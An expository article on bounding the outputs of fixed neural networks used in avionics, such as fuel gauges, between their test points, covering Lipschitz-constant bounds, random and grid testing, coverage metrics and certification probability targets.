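# Bounding a Fixed Neural Network Between Its Test Points in Avionics

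## Fixed networks in aircraft, and what a spurious reading is

Aircraft computers calculate many of the values they use rather than reading them directly from sensors. For example, a computer infers the amount of fuel in a wing tank from pressures or probe signals and from the aircraft's tilt. A small neural network can do this kind of calculation. Engineers adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it reproduces a set of known examples, and they freeze the weights before the network goes into the aircraft. The result is called a fixed network, and it always gives the same output for the same input.

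Engineers only have time to evaluate a fixed network at a finite number of inputs, called its test points. Pitch, roll and pressure vary continuously, so there are untested inputs between any two test points, and the network could give a wrong output for some of them. Bounding the network between its test points means proving a limit on what it can output for those untested inputs, or on how far its output can be from the correct one.

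### Why a network in place of a table

Fuel gauging shows why engineers would want a network for this job. When an aircraft banks, the fuel runs to one side of the tank, so the same quantity stands at a different height above the same sensor. Engineers traditionally correct for this with a look-up table. They use a geometric model of the tank to compute the fuel quantity for a grid of attitudes and fuel heights, and the aircraft's computer interpolates between the stored results.

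The trouble is the size of the grid, which multiplies with each added input. *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent Zakrzewski filed in 1999 for the equipment maker Simmonds Precision Products, describes a table with three inputs, the coefficients of the plane that the fuel surface forms. With 20 grid points on each axis, such a table holds 20³ = 8,000 entries. The patent also lists five inputs that describe the tank's state more fully: two attitude angles, the height of the fuel, its temperature and the magnitude of the acceleration. With 20 grid points for each, the table would need 20⁵ = 3.2 million entries.

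A network grows much more slowly. Zakrzewski's has one layer of p "hidden neurons" between its n inputs and its output, and it computes

f(x) = Σₖ wₖ·γ(vₖ·x + bₖ) + b₀, with k running from 1 to p.

Here x is the list of inputs, and each neuron k has its own list of input weights vₖ. The product vₖ·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, and the bias bₖ shifts that sum to give s. The activation function γ is an S-shaped curve applied to s, usually the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) or the hyperbolic tangent, both of which flatten out for large positive and negative sums. The output weight wₖ sets how much the neuron contributes to the total, and the output bias b₀ shifts the total. A network with n inputs and p neurons therefore has np + 2p + 1 stored numbers. With 20 neurons, that is 101 numbers for three inputs and 141 for five. Only training and checking can show whether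 20 neurons are enough to match the table.

The network can also take the raw sensor signals, so the computer does not have to work out the fuel surface first. Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, built a fuel gauge that computes fuel mass from nine pressure readings and three components of acceleration. Their network has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 neurons and stores about 3,300 numbers, whereas a table over the twelve inputs would need a trillion entries with only ten grid points per axis. The network took about six millionths of a second per estimate, while a statistical sampling method they tried on the same problem averaged 26 seconds and sometimes failed to settle on an accurate estimate. Sidrane and colleagues had no formula for the height of the fuel at each sensor, so they still needed tables, computed from a design model of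 the tank, as the truth against which to judge the network.

### Training and operation

Zakrzewski thinks neural networks have a reputation for unpredictability because people confuse how a network is trained with how it runs. In training, an optimisation program adjusts the weights to minimise the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the known right answers. Where that search ends may be hard to predict. Training can also fail unnoticed, by producing a network that fits its examples too closely and behaves badly elsewhere. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) names this problem, overtraining, as the thing to check for in safety-critical work. Once training stops, however, nothing random remains. The formula above consists of multiplications, additions and one smooth curve, so anyone who knows the weights can calculate the output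 by hand. One can therefore examine the finished network without asking how it got its weights.

None of this applies to a network that keeps learning in flight. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, describe one for a NASA flight-control system on an F-15, where the network learns during operation to correct for changes in the aircraft's aerodynamics, such as those caused by a broken control surface. Because its weights change, the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Gupta and Schumann therefore attach a statistical error band to each output as the network produces it, which is much weaker than a limit proved in advance. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, make the same distinction between "pre-trained" and "online learning"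 networks and judge the pre-trained kind easier to verify. Their checklist includes checking for unexpected jumps in the curve between the stored data points.

It is unclear how much of this has reached ordinary aircraft. Mackall and colleagues mention a pre-trained network that flew as software for experimental vehicles, in a limited part of the flight envelope. In the system they describe, such a network supplied aerodynamic coefficients to the flight controls and did not replace a sensor. *Neural networks for the identification of degraded components* (Arcuri, Masciullo and Bertola, 2023) reports that engineers at the manufacturer Leonardo trained a network with one hidden layer to compute fuel quantity from probe signals and load factors, but they use it to find worn-out probes and not to drive the cockpit display. Sidrane and colleagues wrote in 2022 that American certification requirements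 had largely kept neural networks off aircraft because there were no good ways to verify them. None of these works documents a certified aircraft system that computes a sensor reading with a fixed network, though one may exist.

### What a table guarantees between its entries

Zakrzewski argues that certifying a fixed network should be no harder than certifying a table, since both compute a function from stored numbers. He allows one substantial difference, which is central to the subject.

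The grid of a table divides the input domain, the full range of inputs for which the table is meant to work, into small boxes, or cells. To find the value at some point, the computer fetches the entries at the corners of the surrounding cell and averages them, giving more weight to the nearer corners. With one input, a point that lies a fraction t of the way from the left entry Φ₀ to the right entry Φ₁ gets the value

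φ = (1 − t)·Φ₀ + t·Φ₁.

With n inputs a cell has 2ⁿ corners, and the weight of each corner is a product of such fractions. The weights are never negative and they always add up to one. A weighted average of this kind cannot be larger than the largest corner entry or smaller than the smallest. To learn the highest value that the table can ever return, an engineer reads through the entries and notes the biggest. (Zakrzewski also claims that the value only rises or only falls along any straight line within a cell. That is true of lines parallel to an axis, but not of diagonals: with corner entries 0, 1, 0 and 1 in order around a square, the value along the diagonal between the two zeros climbs to one half and comes down again. The limit set by the corners holds regardless.)

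A network offers no such limit. Take a made-up example with one input, running from 0 to 1 across a cell, and two neurons:

f(x) = 100·tanh(40x − 16) − 100·tanh(40x − 24) + 500.

The two neurons cancel at x = 0 and x = 1, so the output is 500 at both points. Halfway between, they add together and the output is almost exactly 700. A table with 500 at both corners would return 500 everywhere between them. Testing the network only at the corners would give two correct readings and miss the 40 per cent error between them.

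The formula for this network has only seven stored numbers, and none of them is 700. This illustrates Zakrzewski's point that a network's limits, unlike a table's, can't be read from its stored numbers and have to be derived by some further argument. His method derives them from the outputs at the test points and a bound, calculated from the weights, on how fast the output can change.

### What counts as a spurious reading

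Engineers fear errors like the bump in the example when a network takes a sensor's place. A reading is spurious if its inputs are valid, it is wrong by more than the allowed error, and it carries no failure flag.

Noise is the small random scatter on every sensor signal. A designer states how large it may be, and inputs within that limit still count as valid. The network has to keep its error within the allowance for all of them, so a large error triggered by ordinary noise is also spurious. A bias is a steady offset, such as one from a badly calibrated probe. It shifts the readings over a wide range of conditions, so a comparison with a known quantity of fuel tends to reveal it but is unlikely to reveal a narrow bump.

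A failed sensor gives the network a false input. Arcuri and colleagues took one fuel probe's signal from a test flight and temporarily amplified it. Their network's estimate of the fuel mass dropped by a nearly constant amount until the signal returned to normal. The network applied its formula correctly to a wrong number, so the remedy is to monitor the probes. An input outside the domain is a different problem, because nobody has claimed that the network works there. Table software commonly moves such an input to a nearby point inside the domain, and Zakrzewski has the network software do the same.

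The border is not always this clear. *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network*, another patent, notes that while an aircraft changes attitude or accelerates, a single snapshot of the sensor values does not uniquely determine the state of the tank. Two different quantities of fuel could then produce the same snapshot, and a fixed network, which receives only the snapshot, gives the same output for both. If that output is too far from the true quantity, it is a spurious reading by the definition, unless the designer has excluded such moments from the input domain.

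A fixed network also gives the same spurious reading every time the aircraft brings it back to the same input. The reading stays wrong for as long as the input stays inside the bump.

### Qantas flight 72

The best-documented case of unflagged false readings upsetting an airliner involved no neural network, which makes it a useful test of the definition. *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's three-year investigation of the event. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of the three units that supply air and motion data to the other systems began to send out brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than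 two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

To guard against spurious readings, the computers compared the angle of attack from all three units. They normally averaged two of these values, but if either differed too much from the others, they used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This did not protect against a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first.

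The spikes probably occurred because the faulty unit labelled the value of one quantity as another. Many of the false angles read 50.625 degrees, which is consistent with an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. The units send each value in binary. The bit that stands for 32,768 feet in an altitude stands for 45 degrees in an angle of attack, and the bit three places lower stands for 4,096 feet or 5.625 degrees. An altitude of 37,000 feet sets both bits. The flight recorder did not keep the finer bits for the angle, so the recorded value would be 45 + 5.625 = 50.625 degrees.

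These readings were spurious by the definition. They were far too large for an aircraft in level cruise, and the ATSB stresses that the unit sent them as valid data without a relevant fault message to the crew. The same fault also produced wrong values for pitch attitude and other motion data, but the unit flagged those as invalid, so they fall outside the definition. The investigators suspected that a rare trigger had acted on a slightly vulnerable processor, which is a very different cause from a bump in a network. The unit worked normally again after someone switched it off and on. A proof about a network's formula would not protect against such a fault, because it covers the function and not the hardware that runs it.

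### How rare a wrong reading has to be

Aviation rules do not ask that nothing ever fail. They weigh each "failure condition", a state of the system or the aircraft that one or more failures bring about, by its worst effects, and the worse the effects the rarer it has to be. The ATSB sets out the European guidance that applied when regulators certified the A330:

| Class | Effects include | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
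|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, deaths | Below 10⁻⁹ ("extremely improbable") |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious injury or death of a few occupants | At most 10⁻⁷ ("extremely remote") |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; injuries | At most 10⁻⁵ ("remote") |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 10⁻⁵ ("probable") |

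The ATSB classed the upset on Qantas 72 as hazardous. It was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340, a rate of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate was within the permitted range, but Airbus still redesigned the software.

A wrong fuel reading's place in the table depends on the aircraft and on what else uses the number. Sidrane and colleagues consider a pilot who believes the aircraft can fly further than it can. In the military aircraft that Arcuri and colleagues work on, the flight control system also uses the fuel quantity, because fuel shifts the centre of gravity.

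A probability per hour also fits a fixed network badly. Probes corrode and processors fail, and engineers can count how often. A network's formula does not wear out, but its input domain may contain a region where the output is too far off. If it does, the rate of spurious readings is the rate at which flights enter that region. American guidance from 1988 described a similar difficulty with software in general. It stated that assessing the number or kind of errors left in a finished program was not feasible, and it referred manufacturers to a software development standard. For a fixed network, an engineer can instead estimate from samples how often flights would enter a bad region, or try to prove that the domain contains none.

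## What test points can and cannot show

The usual evidence for a fixed network is a list of test points at which its reading was right. This is evidence that the network is also right between those points only if its error cannot change much over the distance from one point to the next.

### A spike that 101 tests miss

The bump in the earlier example filled the whole gap between two test points. A much narrower one can hide in a finer grid. Suppose a network has one input x, which runs from 0 to 1, and gives the contents of a tank as a percentage. Its error, the network's reading minus the true one, is

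e(x) = 10·[tanh(2000(x − 0.5045)) − tanh(2000(x − 0.5055))].

An engineer tests the network at 101 points, spaced 0.01 apart. At x = 0.50, the two terms are tanh(−9) and tanh(−11). Both are almost exactly −1, so they cancel and leave an error of about 0.0000003 percentage points. At x = 0.51, both terms are almost exactly +1 and also cancel. The error at the other 99 points is even smaller. But at x = 0.505, between these two test points, the terms are tanh(1) = 0.76 and tanh(−1) = −0.76. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.52, so the error is 15.2 percentage points. If the tank is half full there, the gauge shows about 65 per cent.

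Adding two neurons to an otherwise perfect network is enough to produce this spike. If the allowed error is one percentage point, the reading is out of limits from about x = 0.5038 to x = 0.5062, about a quarter of the gap between adjacent test points.

A grid ten times finer would include x = 0.505 and reveal the error. But if the weight of 2,000 becomes 20,000 and the two centres move to 0.50545 and 0.50555, a spike of the same height fits between 0.505 and 0.506, and the finer grid misses it too. Ordinary training may rarely produce weights this large, but an engineer can't tell from correct readings at the test points whether it did.

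If the engineer knew that the error could never change by more than 200 percentage points per unit of x, the 101 tests would be enough to bound the error at every input. No input is more than 0.005 away from a test point, so the error could differ from a tested value by at most 200 × 0.005 = 1 point. In the example, however, the error climbs at up to about 18,700 points per unit. A limit on the rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant, and Zakrzewski's 1999 method calculates one from the network's weights. The tests alone can't establish one, because two neighbouring results show only the net change between their points, not how the error varied in between.

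### Why code coverage does not help

Software engineers commonly check whether they have tested enough by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the program's code the tests have run. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, and decision coverage requires them to take every branch both ways. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that avionics guidance calls for a stricter measure in the most critical software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Under MC/DC, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision of the form "if A and B" needs three tests: one with both true, one with only A false and one with only B false.

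In ordinary software this is useful, since code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. It finds almost nothing in the code that runs a fixed network, because that code multiplies, adds and applies the same activation function to each neuron, in the same order for every input. The test at x = 0.50 runs every statement that the input x = 0.505 would run. Some networks use a different activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. This adds a branch, but all the neurons can share the same line of code, so a handful of tests will exercise both outcomes.

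Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined the coverage targets in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. They conclude that a network can meet these targets, but that this shows little about how it behaves, because its behaviour depends on its weights rather than its control flow. They cite an earlier finding that a single random input was enough for 100 per cent code coverage.

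### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. High neuron coverage is usually harder to achieve than high code coverage. All 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks.

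Neuron coverage would not have exposed the spike. At x = 1, both neurons in the example output almost exactly 1, so a single test there covers both.

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews several finer measures. One of them, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of each neuron's output into k sections and counts how many of these the tests reach. It does better on the example, where the 101 tests only produce neuron outputs very close to −1 or +1. With ten sections, they reach two per neuron and score 20 per cent. To fill the missing sections, an engineer would have to test near x = 0.5045, where the error is already almost 10 points. But because k-multisection coverage counts each neuron's sections separately, tests of a network with several inputs can take every neuron through its full range without producing the combination of outputs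 that causes the error.

Experiments give little reason to trust a high coverage score. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared coverage with the share of adversarial inputs in a test set, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. It found no moderate or strong positive correlation for any of five structural measures. A smaller experiment, with 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each, used a measure modelled on MC/DC and found a correlation of −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) correlated coverage with the number of faults that test sets revealed and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

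Coverage has some value as a way of searching for errors. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison between coverage-driven testing and gradient-based testing, which uses the slope of the network's output to search for inputs that the network gets wrong. It confirmed that coverage-driven testing was less effective. But retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found, which suggests that the two methods find different faults. The correlation studies used image classifiers, so it is less certain how these measures behave on a small network that computes a sensor reading. But the two-neuron example shows that full neuron coverage does not rule out a spike in such a network.

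### Random test points

Drawing the test points at random lets an engineer calculate how likely the tests are to miss a bad region of a given size, but it still leaves gaps between the points.

Let p be the probability that a random input gives an error above the allowance. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the spike in the example has p = 0.0025. With 101 random tests, the chance of missing it is 78 per cent, and reducing that to 1 per cent would take about 1,870 tests.

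To plan a test, the engineer works in the other direction. He chooses the failure probability p that he wants to rule out and the chance δ that he will accept of being misled. He then needs (1 − p)ᴺ to be no larger than δ, which for small p gives

N ≈ ln(1/δ)/p.

Showing with 99 per cent confidence (δ = 0.01) that a network's failure probability is below one in a billion (p = 10⁻⁹) takes about 4.6 billion tests, all of which must pass. The 99 per cent describes the test, not the network. A network that failed more often than one time in a billion would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing every test.

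Zakrzewski (2004) builds a verification method on this arithmetic in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, a European patent application. He wanted an alternative to his own earlier method, which tests the network on a grid whose size, like a table's, multiplies with each added input. With 20 intervals per axis, a grid over ten inputs has 1.67 × 10¹³ points and one over twenty has 2.78 × 10²⁶. He calculates that at 20 million evaluations per second, the ten-input grid would take just under ten days and the twenty-input grid more than four hundred billion years. The formula for N does not contain the number of inputs, so adding inputs makes each test somewhat slower but does not change the number of tests.

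The number of tests required was still discouraging at first. The general formula for estimating a probability by random sampling, which uses Chernoff bounds, has p² in the denominator where the formula above has p. It has to cover cases in which some tests fail, where the estimate is much less precise. Zakrzewski noticed that he could ignore those cases, since a network that fails even one test has failed verification. The table uses his figures for δ = 10⁻⁹, with the time the tests would take on one processor at a microsecond each.

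| Failure probability to rule out | Tests by the general formula | Tests if none may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 × 10¹³ (4 months) | 2.07 × 10⁷ (21 seconds) |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.04 × 10¹⁹ (330,000 years) | 2.07 × 10¹⁰ (under 6 hours) |

He also does a Bayesian analysis, which gives a probability for the network itself but needs an assumption about p before any testing. He starts by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is a very pessimistic assumption about the training, because it makes a network that is wrong 95 per cent of the time as likely as one that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. After M tests without a failure, the probability that the next random input gives a wrong reading is 1/(M + 2), which is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for 2.07 × 10¹⁰ tests. The required number of tests is practically the same as before. He warns that an analyst could get almost any answer by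 choosing the starting assumption to suit.

### Is it feasible?

Computing time is not a serious obstacle for fast software. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, calls the method a viable alternative to the deterministic one on the computers of the time. He admits that a microsecond per test is optimistic. But even at ten microseconds, 2 × 10¹⁰ tests would take little more than two days on one processor, and less if split across several.

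Computers produce "random" numbers from a fixed formula, and the sequence eventually repeats. Each test needs one number per input, so 2 × 10¹⁰ tests of a five-input network use 10¹¹ numbers. A generator that repeats after 2³² numbers, about 4.3 billion, would produce the same tests over and over.

Sidrane and colleagues accept that sampling on this scale is tractable if the system is fast enough. They contrast it with real-time testing. Koopman and Wagner have argued that showing a system fails no more than once in 10⁹ hours takes at least 10⁹ hours of such testing, or more than 100,000 years.

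Comparing test results with an hourly limit also requires converting tests to flight hours. A gauge that computes ten readings a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each reading were an independent random draw, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would mean about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per reading. (Zakrzewski's application gives 2.78 × 10⁻¹³, which is ten times too high.) Ruling out a failure probability that small, even with δ = 0.01, would take 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tests, or more than five years at a microsecond each.

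Zakrzewski hopes to relax this figure, because other software usually filters the reading and a single wrong value may have no effect. If it took three wrong readings in a row to cause trouble, and the errors were independent, a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per reading would be low enough. But he concedes that the errors are not independent, since an input that has entered a region where the network is wrong will probably still be there a tenth of a second later.

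Suppose x falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a six-hour flight as the tank empties. The input then spends 53 seconds in the bad stretch, and the gauge gives about 530 wrong readings in a row, so a filter that waits for three wrong readings would give no protection. This happens on every flight, although only one input in 400 is bad.

### A small probability does not exclude a spike

Zakrzewski says he would like to show that the set of bad inputs is empty, but that random sampling can only show that it is probably small.

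With several inputs, a set can be extremely small by this measure and still matter to a pilot. Suppose a network has five inputs and a bad region as wide as the spike, 0.0025 of the range, along every axis. (Two neurons could not confine the error in all five directions, but a larger network could.) The region fills 0.0025⁵, or about 10⁻¹³, of the input domain, so a run of 2 × 10¹⁰ uniformly drawn tests would miss it about 998 times in 1,000. The claim that p is below 10⁻⁹ would be true, but the gauge would still be wrong by 15 percentage points whenever the aircraft was in that region.

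The main objection to the method is that p depends on how the engineer draws the inputs. Zakrzewski's basic version draws them uniformly from the whole domain, but aircraft spend most of their time close to level flight and very little at the extremes of pitch and roll. If each of the five inputs stays within one tenth of its range in normal operation, the aircraft uses only 10⁻⁵ of the domain. A bad region that fills 10⁻⁹ of the domain could lie entirely inside that part. The probability of a wrong reading in operation would then be 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times the probability under uniform sampling.

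Zakrzewski proposes drawing the test points from a distribution that matches actual operation. The arithmetic stays the same, and p becomes the probability of failure in operation. Sidrane and colleagues object that the safety claim fails if that distribution is even slightly wrong. This seems right for probabilities near 10⁻⁹, because nobody has enough flight records to say how often an aircraft visits a region that small. An engineer can allow for a limited error in the distribution by running more tests. If no region is more than c times as likely in operation as in the tests, the failure probability in operation is at most c times the tested one, so c times as many tests will compensate, but the engineer needs some reason to believe the value of c.

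Zakrzewski expected regulators to resist because they were used to deterministic verification of software, so he offers several arguments to persuade them. The best is that the computer model of the tank, which supplies the right answers for the tests, is only an approximation. Even a complete proof that the network matches the model leaves some doubt about the real tank, so an extra uncertainty of 10⁻⁹ would only add to doubt that already exists. He also points out that engineers already use random simulations to check numerical algorithms that are too complex to analyse. A weaker argument is that a regulator could treat the network as a sensor and its occasional wrong outputs as measurement noise. A fixed network's errors repeat, so they don't tend to average out over many readings as noise does.

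### Newer statistical methods for aerospace

More recent proposals try to use fewer tests or to check each output in flight. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) try to use fewer tests for a network that finds the runway in camera images. Their algorithm runs the network under a few chosen conditions, fits a simple statistical model of where it fails, and uses that model to decide where to test next. They describe the conditions by the distance to the runway and the angle of the approach, and give each a probability distribution. The requirement was a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per approach. They deliberately stopped the demonstration early, after 33 iterations, when the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, to show what an applicant could do next, such as using the detector only within two nautical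 miles of the runway. They say the work was supplementing the certification process of an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

This seems a good way to find large regions where a network fails. It is less suited to finding spikes, because the fitted model fills in the space between the tests, and a narrow region that contains no test point does not affect the model. The missing premise is the same as for the grid of 101 points.

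Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, check individual outputs instead of the whole network. Each time the network classifies an input, their monitor draws random inputs from a small region around it and counts how many get the same label. If enough do, the monitor accepts the output. Otherwise, it flags the output for a human expert. They choose the size of the region and the required number of matches by trying many combinations on correctly classified inputs and on adversarial ones made with known attacks, then keeping the one that best separates the two groups. They tested the method on two image classifiers and claim that for some categories of image the success rate is high enough to meet aerospace requirements.

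A similar check might well catch the spike. If a monitor sampled inputs within 0.005 of x = 0.505, and the true reading hardly changed there, only about 4 per cent of the results would be within one percentage point of the gauge's reading. The monitor would flag the reading, so it would no longer be spurious by the definition used here, but the pilot would still have no fuel figure. A wide, flat bump would pass the check, because the results for nearby inputs would all be wrong by the same amount.

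The claim about aerospace requirements also needs some caution. Katz and colleagues themselves cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the number of test images limits how low an error rate a test can establish. If a monitor judged 10,000 random images without a mistake, we could conclude with 99 per cent confidence only that its error rate was below about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per image.

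## Bounding the output between test points from the network's weights

Random tests can make a hidden spike in the output improbable, but ruling one out requires a Lipschitz constant. Zakrzewski calculates this constant from the network's weights with elementary arithmetic and uses it to derive a value bound, a proven lower and upper limit on the output over the whole input domain.

### How fast the output can change

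A number K is a Lipschitz constant of a function f if, for any two inputs x and z,

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ K·‖x − z‖.

Here ‖x − z‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. This distance means little if one input is in degrees and another in pascals, so the examples below assume that the engineer has scaled every input to run from 0 to 1. If K satisfies the condition, so does any larger number. An engineer who can't find the smallest K can therefore use an overestimate, which gives a wider but still valid bound. An underestimate could invalidate the proof, so a method is called sound only if it never underestimates K.

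For a network with one hidden layer, K follows from the formula f(x) = Σₖ wₖ·γ(vₖ·x + bₖ) + b₀. Suppose the input moves from z to x. The sum inside neuron k changes by vₖ·(x − z), which is at most ‖vₖ‖·‖x − z‖, where ‖vₖ‖ is the length of the neuron's list of input weights. The activation function turns this into a change in the neuron's output that is at most γ'max times as large, where γ'max is the steepest slope of the activation curve. That slope is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 1/4 for the logistic function, and both curves reach it where the sum is zero. The output weight then multiplies the change by wₖ. In the worst case all the neurons push the output the same way, so

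K = γ'max·Σₖ |wₖ|·‖vₖ‖.

The biases drop out, because they affect where a neuron is steep but not how steep it gets.

Zakrzewski also gives a matrix version, K = γ'max·‖w‖·‖V‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector of output weights and ‖V‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix V whose rows are the vₖ. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. Computing it takes an eigenvalue routine, and he worries that the routine might need certifying too, so he substitutes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm.

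With the Frobenius norm, the matrix version never gives a lower value than the neuron-by-neuron formula and can give a far higher one. Take one input and two tanh neurons, with input weights of 1 and 100 and output weights of 10 and 0.1. The neuron formula gives 10·1 + 0.1·100 = 20. The matrix version gives about 10 × 100 = 1,000, because it multiplies the large output weight of one neuron by the large input weight of the other. With the true spectral norm, the matrix version sometimes gives a lower value than the neuron formula, mainly when the neurons respond to different inputs. For two neurons with separate inputs and all weights equal to 1, the neuron formula gives 2 and the spectral version 1.41. In Zakrzewski's simulation trials, the neuron formula usually gave the lower value. He recommends calculating every version and using the lowest result.

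There is also a crude limit that needs neither tests nor slopes. A hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so a tanh network satisfies

|f(x) − b₀| ≤ Σₖ |wₖ|

for every conceivable input. (The patent's formula for this limit squares the weights and omits b₀, which can't be right. Two neurons with output weights of 0.5 can together contribute almost 1, while the sum of the squares is 0.5 and its square root is 0.71.) Zakrzewski notes that the crude limit may be much wider than the range of outputs the network produces on its intended domain, which is why he turns to test points.

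### From the corners of a cell to everything inside it

His first procedure goes as follows:

1. Set a lower and an upper limit for each input, so that the input domain is a box.
2. Divide each axis into equal steps, which cuts the box into cells, and take the corners of the cells as test points. Five points on one axis and four on another, for example, make 20 test points and 12 cells.
3. Calculate K from the weights.
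4. Evaluate the network at every test point.
5. For each cell, take the mean ȳ of the outputs at its corners. The output anywhere in the cell lies between ȳ − K·Dmax and ȳ + K·Dmax.
6. Take the lowest of the cells' lower bounds and the highest of their upper bounds. Together they hold over the whole domain.

(The patent's description misprints the last step and makes the overall upper bound a minimum. Its claims correctly make it a maximum.)

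Step 5 works because the output at a point x differs from the output at any corner by at most K times the distance to that corner. Averaging this bound over the corners shows that f(x) differs from ȳ by at most K times the mean distance from x to the corners. Dmax is the largest value of this mean distance in the cell. With one input and a spacing of Δ, a point's distances to the two ends of its cell add up to Δ, so Dmax is Δ/2. With more inputs, the mean distance is largest when x is itself a corner. For equal spacing Δ on every axis, this gives Dmax = 0.85Δ for two inputs, 1.12Δ for three and 1.52Δ for five.

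With one input, we can draw the argument. From the output at the left of two neighbouring test points, we draw two lines to the right, with slopes K and −K. The network's graph must stay in the cone between them, because the output can't change at a rate greater than K. A second cone opens to the left from the output at the right-hand test point. The graph must stay inside both cones, which overlap in a parallelogram with the two outputs at opposite corners. The cones' upper edges meet at its top, at height ȳ + K·Δ/2, and their lower edges meet at its bottom, at height ȳ − K·Δ/2. These heights are the bounds in step 5.

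With several inputs, averaging makes the bound slightly looser. If all the corners of a three-input cell have the same output, the cones meet 0.87KΔ above that output, which is K times the distance from the centre of the cell to a corner. The averaged bound is 1.12KΔ above it.

The network that produced the bump in the first example has two neurons with input weights of 40 and output weights of 100 and −100, plus an output bias of 500. Its K is 100·40 + 100·40 = 8,000. With test points only at x = 0 and x = 1, the margin K·Dmax is 4,000, so the bound runs from −3,500 to 4,500, which is much looser than the crude limit of 500 ± 200. With 1,001 test points, the margin shrinks to 4, and the procedure proves that the output stays between 496 and about 704. The true range is 500 to just under 700.

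The patent's claims suggest that the software is verified if the bounds "can be determined". This seems too weak a test, because the procedure always produces two numbers. It would be more useful to check that they lie within the range that the rest of the system can accept. Even then, a bound on the value shows only that the reading is possible. A reading of 65 per cent for a half-full tank is within any sensible range, so excluding spurious readings requires a bound on the error.

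### The hidden spike

The error in the spike example has the form of a two-neuron network, so the same procedure bounds it. (Usually the error also depends on the reference function, which needs a limit of its own.) The output weights are 10 and −10 and both input weights are 2,000, so K = 10·2,000 + 10·2,000 = 40,000 percentage points per unit of x. The 101 test points are 0.01 apart, so the margin is 40,000 × 0.005 = 200 percentage points. Since the tested errors were practically zero, the procedure can prove only that the error lies between −200 and +200. The crude limit narrows this to ±20. Both ranges far exceed the allowance of one percentage point, so verification correctly fails.

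Had the weights given K = 20, the same 101 results would have proved that the error never exceeds about 0.1 points.

Because K is an overestimate, the check can fail even when there is no spike. The engineer can find out whether there is one by refining the grid. With a spacing of 0.0005, no input is more than 0.00025 from a test point, and the margin is 10 points. The error at any input can exceed the error at the nearest test point by no more than the margin. The spike peaks at 15.2 points, so wherever the grid falls, at least one test would show an error of 5.2 points or more. As the grid gets finer, either the margin becomes small enough for a proof or a test lands on the fault.

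### What it costs

The first drawback is that K overstates the steepest slope. In the spike example, K is 40,000, but the true maximum slope is only about 18,700. K is calculated as if both neurons were steepest at the same input and pushed the output in the same direction. In fact they are steepest at different inputs and push in opposite directions. The overestimate can be arbitrarily large. If two neurons have identical input weights and biases but opposite output weights, they cancel completely and the true slope is zero, however large K is.

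The second drawback is more serious. With 101 points per axis, a network with one input needs 101 evaluations, one with three inputs needs about 1 million, and one with five needs about 10.5 billion. At a microsecond per evaluation, three inputs would take about a second, five about three hours, six about 12 days, and seven more than three years.

Dmax also grows with the number of inputs, so the same spacing gives a wider margin. Suppose K = 20 and the engineer wants a margin of 0.1. One input needs 101 points. Three inputs need 226 points per axis, or 11.5 million in all. Five inputs need 306 per axis, or 2.7 trillion, which would take a month to test at a microsecond per point. This growth led Zakrzewski to turn to random tests in 2004.

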